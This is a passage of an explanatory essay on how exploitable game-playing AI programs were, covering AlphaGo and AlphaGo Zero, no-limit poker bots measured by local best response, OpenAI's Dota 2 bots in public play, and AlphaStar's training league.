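This is good evidence that self-play can repair errors of this kind. But DeepMind already knew about the errors in the test, so a perfect score is not a measure of how many others remained. Someone in Huang's audience had asked how many more holes like the one in game four AlphaGo's network had. The regular order of the corrections is also cause for some concern, because if separate training runs learn the same things in the same order, they may also share the errors that none of them has learned to correct yet.

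AlphaGo Zero, the first version to learn from self-play alone, picked up skills in a different order from people. It was late to understand ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, which human beginners learn among their first lessons. A program could therefore be far advanced and still lack a skill that a human teacher would consider elementary.

### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

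After the loss to Lee, a later version called AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. In a talk that Okun reported from China, Silver said that Master had learned from AlphaGo's own games because they had become the best data available. Master did not learn purely from self-play, however, because Silver and colleagues write that its training began with human games.

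AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat the Seoul version 100–0 under the time limits of the Lee match. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11.

AlphaGo Zero's training also made its search less likely to neglect unlikely moves. When the search finds that an unlikely move is good, the policy network learns to give that move a higher prior. During self-play, random noise with a weight of one quarter also leads the search to some moves it would otherwise ignore. The original AlphaGo's policy network, which was trained on human games, received no such feedback. This feedback helps only in positions that occur in training or resemble those that do.

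These results show that the losing programs were highly exploitable. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, Master's average result against Zero was (11 − 89)/100 = −0.78. Assuming that the programs played each colour equally often, the game value averages zero, so Master's exploitability was about 0.78 or more on a scale that ends at 1. The Seoul version lost every game to Zero, which puts its exploitability at the maximum. Master was therefore close to maximally exploitable despite its perfect record against the best human players. Zero's own exploitability remained unknown.

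AlphaGo Zero won because it was the stronger player in general, not because it found a particular weakness. Wang and colleagues make this distinction in their work on KataGo, treating non-transitivity as the sign of a specific weakness. Their adversaries beat KataGo at superhuman settings but lost to human amateurs.

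## No-limit poker from 2016: close matches between highly exploitable bots

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) used a fairly simple calculation to show that four competition programs could each lose more than four times as much as a player who folds every hand. Yet matches between the best programs of that year had been very close. DeepMind's evidence that the Seoul version of AlphaGo was highly exploitable had come from building a much stronger Go program.

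### The game and its bots

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em has the same cards and four betting rounds as the limit game, but players choose how much to bet, up to all their remaining chips. In the Annual Computer Poker Competition, the big blind is 100 chips and both players start each hand with 20,000. A player may therefore have thousands of legal bets at a single decision, and the opponent may have thousands of raises in reply. This gives the game more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁴ in limit hold'em.

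Calculating an exact best response in limit hold'em took 76 processor-days. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of decision points, the same calculation for no-limit would take about 10¹⁴⁶ times as long, which is infeasible with any plausible number of processors.

Like the limit bots, the leading competition bots solved an abstraction, but they had to simplify the betting as well as the cards. They merged hands with similar strength and similar chances of improving, and allowed only a few bet sizes, usually fixed fractions of the pot. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper about a later poker program, reports that this shrinks the game to around 10¹⁴ situations. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) can then approximate an equilibrium of the smaller game.

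Opponents can still bet any amount, so the bot must translate each bet into one of the sizes in its abstraction. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the opponent bets 70, and the bot treats this as a bet of 50. If there is no further betting, calling a bet of 50 risks 50 chips to win 150, which is profitable if the bot wins more than 25% of the time. Calling a bet of 70 risks 70 to win 170, which requires about 29%. The bot will therefore call with some hands that win between 25% and 29% of the time, and these calls lose money on average.

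### How local best response works

Lisý and Bowling's method, local best response, plays ordinary hands of poker against the bot. It can look up how likely the bot is to take each action with any hand, but not which hand the bot holds.

A deck of 52 cards contains 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. The responder starts by giving equal probability to every pair that doesn't include one of its own cards. Each time the bot acts, the responder multiplies each pair's probability by the probability that the bot would take that action with that pair, then rescales the results so they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives exact probabilities because the responder has the bot's actual strategy.

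To choose its own action, the responder assumes that nobody will bet again afterwards. The bot may fold immediately, but otherwise both players check or call until the end of the hand. Folding counts as zero, since the chips already in the pot are gone either way. The expected gain from calling is

w·P − (1 − w)·c

where P is the number of chips in the pot, c is the cost of calling, and w is the responder's chance of winning at the showdown. The responder calculates w by going through every way of dealing the remaining shared cards. If it adds a bet or raise of b chips, the expected gain is

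f·P + (1 − f)·[w′·(P + b) − (1 − w′)·(c + b)]

where f is the probability that the bot folds and w′ is the responder's chance of winning against the hands with which the bot stays in. The responder takes the action with the highest expected gain, or folds if none is positive.

For example, suppose all five shared cards are on the table, the pot holds 100 chips, and the bot has a strong, a medium or a weak hand with equal probability. The responder's hand beats only the weak one. The bot now checks, which it does with 20% of strong hands, 80% of medium hands and all weak hands. After the check, the probabilities are 10% for strong, 40% for medium and 50% for weak.

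If the responder checks too, it wins half the time, for an expected gain of 50 chips. Suppose the bot always folds a weak hand to a bet and never folds a strong one. It folds a medium hand half the time to a bet of 50 and three-quarters of the time to a bet of 100. The bot then folds to a bet of 50 with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the responder loses whenever the bot calls, so the expected gain is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55. The bot folds to a bet of 100 with probability 0.8, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. The responder therefore bluffs with 100 chips.

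The responder's average winnings are a lower bound on the bot's exploitability because the responder plays legal poker, using only the bot's strategy, its own cards and what both players can see on the table. A best response can use the same information, so it wins at least as much on average. The responder plays both seats, which cancels out the advantage of acting last, so only sampling error can push its measured winnings above the true exploitability.

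### Small margins in the 2016 competition and large losses in the test

Carnegie Mellon University's Baby Tartanian8 won the 2016 competition, ahead of Eric Jackson's Slumbot and Unfold Poker's Act1. Slumbot lost to the winner by about 12 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h), and Act1 lost to the other two by about 17 on average. Every match among the three had a margin under 24 mBB/h, which is less than half of what a professional hopes to win from an opponent.

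Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot, Act1 and two versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean. For each setting they played 50,000 hands twice, with the players swapping seats and cards to reduce the effect of luck. The settings differed in which bets the responder could consider and in which rounds it could consider them. In other rounds it only checked or called. The largest menu had 56 bets, made up of all-in and 55 sizes from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot. The table uses their figures and gives the bots' losses in mBB/h with 95% confidence intervals.

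| Responder's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only, all rounds | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| Pot-sized bet or all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| 56 bets, all rounds | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| 56 bets, last two rounds | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

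Each bot's worst result shows, with 97.5% confidence, that it can be exploited for more than 3,180 mBB/h. That is more than four times the 750 mBB/h lost by folding every hand, and more than 130 times the largest margin among the top three bots in 2016. The matches between those three therefore gave no indication that they could lose this much.

The responder could win most of this money with just two ordinary bet sizes, pot-sized and all-in. Lisý and Bowling attribute more of the bots' losses to merged cards than to translated bets. Even a responder that never bet or raised, and only chose when to fold, won at least 407 mBB/h from every bot.

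Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition, but its largest loss in the test was 3,302 mBB/h, compared with 4,020 for Slumbot. Moravčík and colleagues describe the two bots as statistically indistinguishable in head-to-head play, so the match result may have been luck. The test does not prove that Act1 is less exploitable either, because Act1 could have a larger weakness that the responder missed. Still, the same opponent could win hundreds of mBB/h more from Slumbot than from Act1, a much larger difference than the match margin of under 20 mBB/h.

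Baby Tartanian8's developers could not provide it in time for the test. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too, because the developers had simplified its mixed strategy to fit the competition's disk space limit.

### When the responder wins too little

The responder considers only its next action, so it can bet too early. Lisý and Bowling demonstrated this with a player who always calls. The best response is to wait for all the shared cards and go all-in with the better half of its hands. It then wins three-quarters of those bets and loses one-quarter, so with 200 big blinds at stake its average gain is

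½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand.

When the responder could go all-in in any round, it won only 34 big blinds. It went all-in as soon as its chance of winning exceeded one half, even though later cards might make the hand lose. When it had to wait until the last two rounds, it won 49. Having more options also weakened the test against the competition bots. With all 56 bets available from the start, the responder won 574 mBB/h from Hyperborean 2014, about an eighth of what it won by waiting.

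The bot that Lisý and Bowling call Full Cards merged no cards, but its abstraction allowed only folding, calling, a pot-sized bet and going all-in. It played with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200 to keep the calculation manageable. The responder lost 536 mBB/h when it used the same bet sizes in the last two rounds, but a full best response limited to those sizes would have won 90 mBB/h. A researcher who saw only the first result might have concluded that Full Cards was close to unexploitable.

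Lisý and Bowling then let the responder use all 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, and it won 2,403 mBB/h from Full Cards. A less predictable way of translating bets reduced its winnings only to 1,981 mBB/h. The bot was already highly exploitable in the full game, but the first version of the test lacked the bets needed to reveal this.

A longer look-ahead would make the test stronger while still giving a lower bound. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes local best response as a small search tree that uses a simple poker rule for everything beyond it. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes a way to search further with less computation. If the opponent's strategy is fixed throughout the hand, the program does not need to solve a game between two adapting players. It can work backwards through its look-ahead tree once, starting only from the situations consistent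 with what it has observed.

### Re-solving during play

Lisý and Bowling concluded that approximating an equilibrium in the full game would take a substantially different approach. DeepStack, from Moravčík and colleagues, took such an approach. It computes a new strategy each time it has to act, starting from the actual cards and pot, instead of looking up one computed before the match. It discards the strategy after choosing an action. Libratus, which beat four professional specialists in January 2017, used a similar technique late in the hand.

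Solving part of a poker hand separately is harder than searching from a Go position. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. The optimal strategy is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, all three choices earn zero on average, so a program that looks one move ahead and compares those values can't calculate from them that it should play scissors less often than rock.

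A strategy that looks good from the current decision onwards could make DeepStack more exploitable over the whole game. To avoid this, DeepStack stores the probability of each hand it could hold, given how it has played so far, and the value the opponent can expect from each hand they could hold. At each decision, it uses CFR to solve a game in which the opponent may either play on or accept the stored value for their hand. The opponent will play on only with hands that would earn more than that, so the solution has to avoid giving any hand more than its stored value.

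DeepStack updates both sets of numbers after its own action and leaves them unchanged after the opponent's, whatever the size of the bet, so it doesn't need to translate bets.

Solving each hand to the end would still take too long in the first two betting rounds, so DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current round and uses a neural network to estimate the values beyond that point. Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on 11 million randomly generated poker situations that they had solved approximately with CFR. DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes in its calculations. These restrictions leave a game with about ten million decision points, which one graphics card solves in under five seconds.

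Moravčík and colleagues proved that the exploitability of this approach is less than

k₁·ε + k₂/√T

where ε is the largest error in the estimated values, T is the number of CFR rounds, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. However, they note that the guarantee no longer holds when the program considers only a few bet sizes, as DeepStack does. The theorem supports the design, but it does not give an upper bound for the program that played.

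*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) tested a related technique in flop hold'em, a no-limit game small enough for exploitability to be calculated. It compared re-solving with the best known method of translating unexpected bets. The re-solving program was more exploitable than the translation method when it assumed that the opponent would follow a single fixed strategy beyond the look-ahead. Allowing the opponent to choose among several strategies reduced exploitability, so re-solving can improve on translation, depending on how the program models the rest of the hand.

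### DeepStack's result against local best response

Moravčík and colleagues ran four versions of the test on DeepStack, and the responder lost in all of them. It lost 428 ± 87 mBB/h when it could only fold or call, 383 ± 219 when it could also make pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds, and 775 ± 255 when it had a choice of 56 bets in those rounds. In the last version, it could use the 56 bets only after the first three shared cards, where DeepStack relies most on its neural network, and it lost 602 ± 214.

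Slumbot lost 3,763 mBB/h to the responder when it could choose among 56 bets in the last two rounds, and Full Cards lost 2,403. DeepStack's advantage in the same setting was far too large to be luck, which is good evidence that it lacked the earlier bots' weaknesses.

The result puts no upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability, though, because a better opponent might find a weakness that the responder missed. The responder lost to Full Cards by an even larger margin than in some of the DeepStack tests, although Full Cards was exploitable even with the same bet sizes. DeepStack could similarly have a weakness that an opponent can exploit only by accepting small losses early in the hand or by planning two bets together. Moravčík and colleagues write that the experiments do not prove DeepStack flawless, and that finding its flaws would require a more sophisticated search.

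DeepStack's matches against people also did not measure how exploitable it was. Thirty-three professionals played 44,852 hands against it and lost 492 mBB/h on average. Of the 11 who completed 3,000 hands, ten lost by a statistically significant margin. These results show that DeepStack was much stronger than these players under the match conditions, but none of them had access to its strategy.

### Later programs

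A program trained by ordinary self-play also passed the test. *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network trained for three days on one server by playing against the best of its own past versions. It had no guarantee of approaching an equilibrium and did not re-solve during play, yet the responder lost to it by more than 335 mBB/h over 40,000 hands. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the program flawless, but conclude that its exploitability is low. That conclusion is too strong, because the Full Cards result shows that a responder can lose heavily to an exploitable bot and that changing the available bets can reverse the result.

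Li and colleagues also played four programs against Slumbot for 100,000 hands each. Their self-play program won by 111 mBB/h and their reconstruction of DeepStack by 103, while a program based on an abstraction lost by 20. A program of handwritten rules, which did not try to compute an equilibrium, won by 57, so beating Slumbot was weak evidence that a program was close to equilibrium. How well a re-solving program plays can also depend heavily on how much computing it does at each move. In a separate experiment, the DeepStack reconstruction beat Slumbot by 93 with 1,000 rounds of CFR per decision but lost by 224 with 500.

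ReBeL, a program by Brown and colleagues, uses re-solving but trains more like AlphaZero than DeepStack did. Its network learns from situations that arise in self-play, whereas DeepStack's learned from random ones, many of which would rarely come up between good players. ReBeL searches during both training and play.

To make this possible, Brown and colleagues treat poker as a game in which both players have the same information. Neither player sees their own cards, and each announces how likely they are to take every action with every possible hand. A referee who can see the cards then acts for them. This game is strategically the same as ordinary poker, but a position now consists of the public cards, the bets, and the probabilities of all the hidden hands. The network can learn a value for such a position, much as AlphaZero's network does for a Go board.

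Brown and colleagues prove that ReBeL converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and report that it beat a top professional at no-limit hold'em by a statistically significant margin. *Student of Games* (2021) extends the combination of search, self-play and game theory to chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. The program provably approaches perfect play as computing and the network's capacity grow, and it beat the strongest openly available no-limit bot. These proofs are a better reason to expect low exploitability than match results alone, but neither a convergence theorem nor a win over another bot shows how close a particular network was to equilibrium when its training stopped.

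Companies have also used matches to evaluate their programs. GTO Wizard AI, made by a poker training company, computes its strategy during play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports that it beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mBB/h over 150,000 hands in 2022, and cites 50 mBB/h as a typical win rate for strong professionals. The win is large and statistically clear, but the company itself reported it, and it measures strength against only one bot.

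The most recent estimate is from Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*. They trained a network by self-play for four days on a single graphics card, without merging cards or re-solving during play. Because the network can choose any bet size, it encounters many sizes in training and doesn't need translation. Over 900,000 hands it was level with an improved version of Slumbot, at 13.5 ± 36.7 mBB/h.

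Kubíček and colleagues give a local best response value of −1,622.7 ± 158.9 mBB/h for the final network, but the sign is ambiguous. If the number is the responder's result, as in the DeepStack tests, the responder lost and found no weakness, so the test gives no useful lower bound on exploitability. If it is the network's own result, like the score against Slumbot, the network lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand, which would make it another highly exploitable program that was competitive in a match.

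## Dota 2, 2017 to 2019: public play against OpenAI's bots

OpenAI tested its Dota 2 bots by inviting people to beat them, first at a tournament in August 2017 and then over the internet for four days in April 2019. Poker researchers, by contrast, could test a bot with a program that had access to the bot's whole strategy.

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls a character called a hero, who earns gold, buys items and grows stronger. Three lanes lined with defensive towers connect the two bases. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps walk down the lanes and attack enemies they meet. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the opposing base. Players see only the parts of the map near their own side's units and buildings. In the one-on-one version, two heroes fight over a single lane, and a player wins by killing the other hero twice or destroying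 a tower.

### The one-on-one bot

OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot played only one-on-one games. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), successive versions won 26 of 27 games against six current or former professionals between 7 and 11 August 2017. One of them, Sumail, a top one-on-one player, lost all six of his games against that day's version and called it unbeatable, but he won two of three against the previous day's version.

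The bot lost only one of the 27 games, to a player called Pajkatt, who bought an item called a magic wand unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight and used the wand to heal. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced anybody with an early wand. OpenAI had trained it with a few dozen permitted lists of purchases, and added Pajkatt's afterwards.

At The International, the Dota 2 world championship, OpenAI let visitors try to beat its bot by any means they liked. The visitors played over 1,000 games. OpenAI does not say how many they won, but it sorts the successful exploits into three kinds.

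In the first, the player attracted the bot's creeps just as they appeared and led them around the map. After several rounds, dozens of creeps were following the player, and the bot's tower eventually fell, presumably because few defenders were left in the lane to stop the player's own creeps from attacking it. A copy of the bot was unlikely to discover this in self-play, because training rewarded it for winning, staying healthy and killing creeps, and leading creeps around earns little until the tower falls.

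In the second exploit, the player bought two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, to move much faster than the bot at the start. The player could then get a quick first kill, but had to use that head start to get another. OpenAI wrote that fixing the exploits would be similar to fixing the problem with Pajkatt's wand, which suggests that the permitted lists did not include this combination. If so, the bot could not have encountered it in self-play.

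The third required real skill, because the player had to kill the bot at the very start of the game by landing three to five "razes", a type of attack spell, in quick succession. Several excellent players, rated between 6,000 and 7,000, managed it, although the bot had beaten a professional rated 8,900 by 3–0. OpenAI does not explain why training left the bot vulnerable. Perhaps the copies it trained against rarely attacked so hard so early, so it had little practice at keeping out of range.

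Earlier versions had also failed because their training was too narrow. OpenAI (2018) reports in *OpenAI Five* that the first agent beat other bots in March 2017 but "got confused against humans". The team then randomised the health, speed and starting level of units during training, and the agent began to beat people. When a test player later found a way to beat it consistently, the team increased the randomisation and the player began to lose.

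### Training OpenAI Five

The five-on-five program, OpenAI Five, trained from June 2018 to April 2019. OpenAI (2019) estimates in *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions* that the program accumulated about 45,000 years of play.

In a fifth of its training games, OpenAI Five faced an older version of itself, and Berner and colleagues designed the choice to favour versions that could still win. Each old version i had a score qᵢ, and the system chose it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. If the current policy beat version i, the system lowered that version's score:

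qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N·pᵢ)

where N is the number of stored versions. If the old version won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by pᵢ compensates for the fact that the system chooses some versions more often than others. On average, a version that still wins half its games therefore loses points half as fast as one that always loses, and the system soon chooses it more often. However, practice against old versions doesn't teach a defence against a strategy that none of them uses.

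The team randomised the heroes on each side and their starting level, gold and speed to make training more varied. A script bought a fixed set of items for each hero, but in training it randomly added, removed or swapped some of them. The team also weakened Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, by a random amount so that the program could learn that killing it was worthwhile.

One of these measures addressed how the program played. At one stage, its five heroes had learned to stay together in a single lane and fight anyone who came near. This worked in the short run but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. The team began assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them for leaving, although a later experiment suggested that this made little difference. The other kinds of randomisation changed the conditions of the game. In all of them, the opponent was still a current or past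 version of the same program.

OpenAI Five also played a restricted game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Scripts handled purchases and the courier, a unit that delivers items. The program received data directly from the game, so it had access to everything visible to its team at once, whereas a person has to move the camera and click to get the same information.

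### Matches against professionals

On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five won its first two games against a team of five strong players, four of them former professionals. OpenAI (2018) reports in *OpenAI Five Benchmark* that the audience then chose a deliberately bad set of heroes for the bot, which estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the third game. The bot lost that game, but the choice of heroes is enough to explain the loss.

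Four days later, the professional team Team Secret beat OpenAI Five in two of three private games. At The International that month, OpenAI Five lost to the professional team paiN Gaming and to a team of Chinese stars. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the bot had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Six days before the event, OpenAI had begun training it for a rule change that replaced five invulnerable couriers with a single vulnerable one. The extra couriers had kept the bot's heroes supplied with healing items, which let them attack constantly. OpenAI did not think the change caused the losses, and put more training first among its remedies.

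From October 2018 to April 2019, OpenAI Five won all 12 of its listed games against four professional teams. The last two, on 13 April, were against OG, the reigning world champions. The April version had used eight times as much training compute as the version that lost in August 2018, and beat it in 99.9% of games. That win rate exaggerates the improvement, because the older version had not trained on the latest update of Dota 2.

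OG had little time to adapt in two games. In a blog post after the match, Irpan quotes an interview with the OG player N0tail, who was sure his team would win at least one game if it played five and believed it would start winning "very very reliably" if it played 50. Irpan predicted that once the bot was open to everyone, somebody would find a strange strategy that worked against it, because the number of people trying would matter more than their skill.

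### The Arena

OpenAI let the public play against the program from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called the Arena, to find out how exploitable the program was. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI switched off the program's learning for the event. Every team therefore faced a fixed policy and could repeat whatever had worked before.

Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five. The bot won 7,215 and lost 42, so the human teams won 0.58% of the games. But 3,140 of the bot's wins were games that the human team abandoned, sometimes immediately after an unfavourable choice of heroes. Without those games, the human teams won 42 of 4,117, or 1.02%. That rate is probably higher than the teams' actual chances, because most people who gave up were losing. However, the 0.58% rate includes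 some games that ended too early to test the bot.

Press reports sometimes mixed the two counts. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* pairs a count of 4,075 wins that excludes abandoned games with a 99.4% win rate that includes them.

No team beat the bots until 459 games had been played. ONE Esports reports that the first to win was Alpha Red, a professional Thai team, after 45 minutes. One team won ten games and three others each won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). On those figures, four teams accounted for 19 of the bots' 42 losses.

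These figures leave only 23 wins for the other 25 of the 29 winning teams that Berner and colleagues count, too few for each to have won once. A likely explanation is that players changed teams. GamesBeat counts 115 winning players, whereas 29 separate teams of five would have had 145. If OpenAI counted a team as new whenever it replaced a player, both counts could be right, and the wins would be more concentrated than the number of teams suggests.

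GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. If this is their combined rate, they played about 175 games, or an average of six each, compared with 2.2 for the other teams. Teams that play more have more chances to win once, so the difference is only weak evidence that practice helped. Excluding the team with ten wins, teams that won at least once still lost roughly four games in five.

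### How unlikely ten straight wins were

ONE Esports describes the ten wins as a streak. Suppose every game was an independent draw in which the human team had the average chance of winning. The probability of winning ten particular games in a row would then be

(42/7,257)¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²³.

Leaving out the abandoned games raises the probability to about 1 × 10⁻²⁰. The streak could have started at many points, but even multiplying the probability that includes them by 7,257 gives only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹.

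The teams therefore did not all have the same small chance of winning, which is unsurprising because some were much better than others. The streak is more useful for estimating how good that team's chances must have been. At most 725 teams could have played ten games each. For there to be even a 5% chance that one of them won all ten, every team would have needed about a 38% chance of winning each game.

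Skill alone probably does not explain such a high chance of winning. Professional teams had just lost 12 games in a row to OpenAI Five, mostly to earlier versions. If they had had a 38% chance of winning each game, they would have lost all 12 only 0.3% of the time. The team with the winning streak either was much better than these professionals or, more plausibly, had found a way of playing that the bot handled badly.

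### How the streak team played

ONE Esports describes the team's strategy but doesn't name the players or a source. The team used split-pushing, in which players spread out over the three lanes and attack buildings while avoiding large fights. They also killed the bot's creeps before they could reach the team's base. Buildings are much harder to damage when no attacking creeps are nearby, so the bot struggled to break through.

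The players used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and get away. The bot was also slow to defend its Ancient. Once the Ancient was exposed, the players quickly destroyed it with items they had bought to damage buildings.

If this account is accurate, the strategy worked by avoiding what the bot did best. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles. It trained against versions of itself that presumably did the same, so it would have had relatively little practice against five opponents who refused to fight. In an online discussion that gwern started about the OG match, one commenter called split-pushing the typical counter to the bot's style, but thought the heroes best suited to split-pushing weren't among the 17 available.

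The bot had trouble with invisibility before the Arena. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reported that human players had used it to escape several times in the August 2018 match. The bot also placed wards, items that reveal part of the map, in useless spots. OpenAI knew about both problems and was working on them, but both remained after eight more months of training.

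Part of the reason may be that the bot did not control its own purchases. During the Arena, OpenAI staff explained in a Reddit thread opened by a team member, nadipity, that a script bought the wards and that the bot seemed to drop them mainly to free up space for other items. They also confirmed that the bot did not receive some information that people can see, such as the location of one damaging area spell. In a tweet quoted by ONE Esports, OpenAI's Greg Brockman wrote that more training would not fix the scripted parts, but that the bot could still learn to deal with invisibility.

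### What four days of open play can show

After the Arena, Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". The evidence supports this fairly narrow claim. Players shared ideas on Reddit and Discord throughout the event, so an easy trick would have spread to hundreds of teams. But the 115 winning players had an average rating of 6,500, well within the top 1%. The 2017 bot had been easier to trick, since leading creeps around the map takes patience but little fighting skill.

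Brockman's further claim that the community had catalogued "every weakness" goes too far. The streak team seems to have found a strategy that worked repeatedly, although it took five coordinated players. Others may not have had time to find one. The Arena was open for 78 hours, and the average team played only two or three games. A typical game lasts about 45 minutes, so the 50 games that N0tail wanted would have taken more than 37 hours.

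Nobody could keep looking for weaknesses after the Arena ended, because OpenAI closed public access and the bots would have needed more training after each update to Dota 2. Outsiders therefore never learned whether other teams could have copied the ten-win strategy, or whether the bots would have learned to counter it with further training.

An internal OpenAI result gives a much higher lower bound on exploitability than the Arena does. Berner and colleagues trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch for two months, using the final version of their code and settings. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which lost fewer than 1% of its public games. By the same calculation as for AlphaGo Master's losses to AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least about 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Like Zero, Rerun was probably just the stronger player,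 so its wins do not point to a particular weakness.

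## AlphaStar, 2019: professional matches and the public ladder

People who played OpenAI's program in the Arena knew what they were facing and could play it as often as they liked. DeepMind tested AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, under nearly opposite conditions. Two professionals faced a different version in every game of their matches, and members of the public later played the program without knowing it. AlphaStar earned a very high rating, but hardly any of its opponents could use what they learned in one game in the next.

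Competitive StarCraft II is usually played one-on-one. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each with different units and buildings. They see the enemy only near their own units, so they have to scout to find out what the other side is building.

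### Ten games against ten agents

In December 2018, AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. DeepMind's January announcement of these results, *AlphaStar* (2019), ranks MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map, although TLO specialises in Zerg.

DeepMind had trained a large group of agents against each other for up to 14 days. It calculated which mixture of agents the rest of the group could exploit least, and drew its players from that mixture, using no agent more than once.

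The agents had different habits. Team Liquid's report, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, mentions one that built masses of disruptors, which fire explosive shots, and others that relied on stalkers, which can teleport short distances. A spectator commenting on the report pointed out that TLO did not know he was facing a new agent each time. He tried to counter what he had just seen, and it didn't work.

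Another commenter replied that several agents amount to one agent that picks its plan at random. This is correct in theory, and an equilibrium strategy may well need such variety. But an opponent can only look for weaknesses in such a mixture after learning how each agent in it plays, and TLO and MaNa played each agent only once in their five games. The matches therefore tested the agents' strength against players who had not faced them before, and provided almost no evidence about how exploitable any single agent was.

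### MaNa's win in the live game

In January 2019, MaNa played one more game, live, against a new prototype and won. The prototype had to move a camera around the map, as people do, whereas the earlier agents had received data on every visible unit on the whole map at once. DeepMind had trained the prototype for only seven days.

MaNa used a warp prism, a flying transport, to drop immortals (heavily armoured ground units) at AlphaStar's base and pick them up again when its army arrived. AlphaStar turned its whole army around each time the transport approached, so the army marched back and forth while MaNa built up his forces. It also chased the transport with oracles, which cannot shoot at flying units. A single phoenix could have shot at the transport and might have ended the harassment. When MaNa finally attacked with his main army, AlphaStar still had mostly basic units.

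David Silver of DeepMind said in a question session afterwards that the weakness might have come from the camera, the shorter training or the agent's different opponents. The camera seems the least likely cause of this mistake, because AlphaStar did react when the transport came, but kept repeating the same unhelpful response. Nobody outside DeepMind could try the same harassment on the ten earlier agents, so the game does not show whether they shared the weakness.

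### Why DeepMind did not rely on plain self-play

*AlphaStar*, DeepMind's October 2019 announcement of the program's final version, describes forgetting how to beat earlier versions of itself as the most obvious drawback of an agent's self-play. This forgetting can trap the agent in a cycle of strategies, which is likely in StarCraft because many units counter each other roughly as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind found that training against a mixture of all past versions, as in fictitious play, still did not produce strong agents.

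Exploration was another problem. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will handle them badly at first and lose more often, so training will discourage their use before the agent learns to use them well. To discover their value by chance, it would have to carry out a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps.

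To get around this, DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people using 971,000 recorded games. Later training penalised it for moving too far from this imitation and sometimes rewarded it for following a human player's opening and choice of units. In a smaller experiment without human data, the agent reached a rating of only 149, on a scale where the game's "very easy" opponent scored 418. With all these uses of human data, it reached 1,540. AlphaStar is therefore only a partial test of self-play, like the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol.

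### The league

DeepMind compared its solution to the way people practise with friends. A practice partner who exposes the other player's flaws is helpful, even without being good against everybody. DeepMind trained 12 agents together for 44 days in what it called a league, and regularly added frozen copies of them as opponents. By the end there were almost 900 copies.

Three main agents, one for each race, were the ones intended to play against people. They spent 35% of their games on self-play, 50% on past players from the whole league, and 15% on old main agents they could no longer beat and past agents built to exploit them. Among past players, the system favoured difficult opponents. It chose each one with a probability proportional to

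(1 − x)ᵖ

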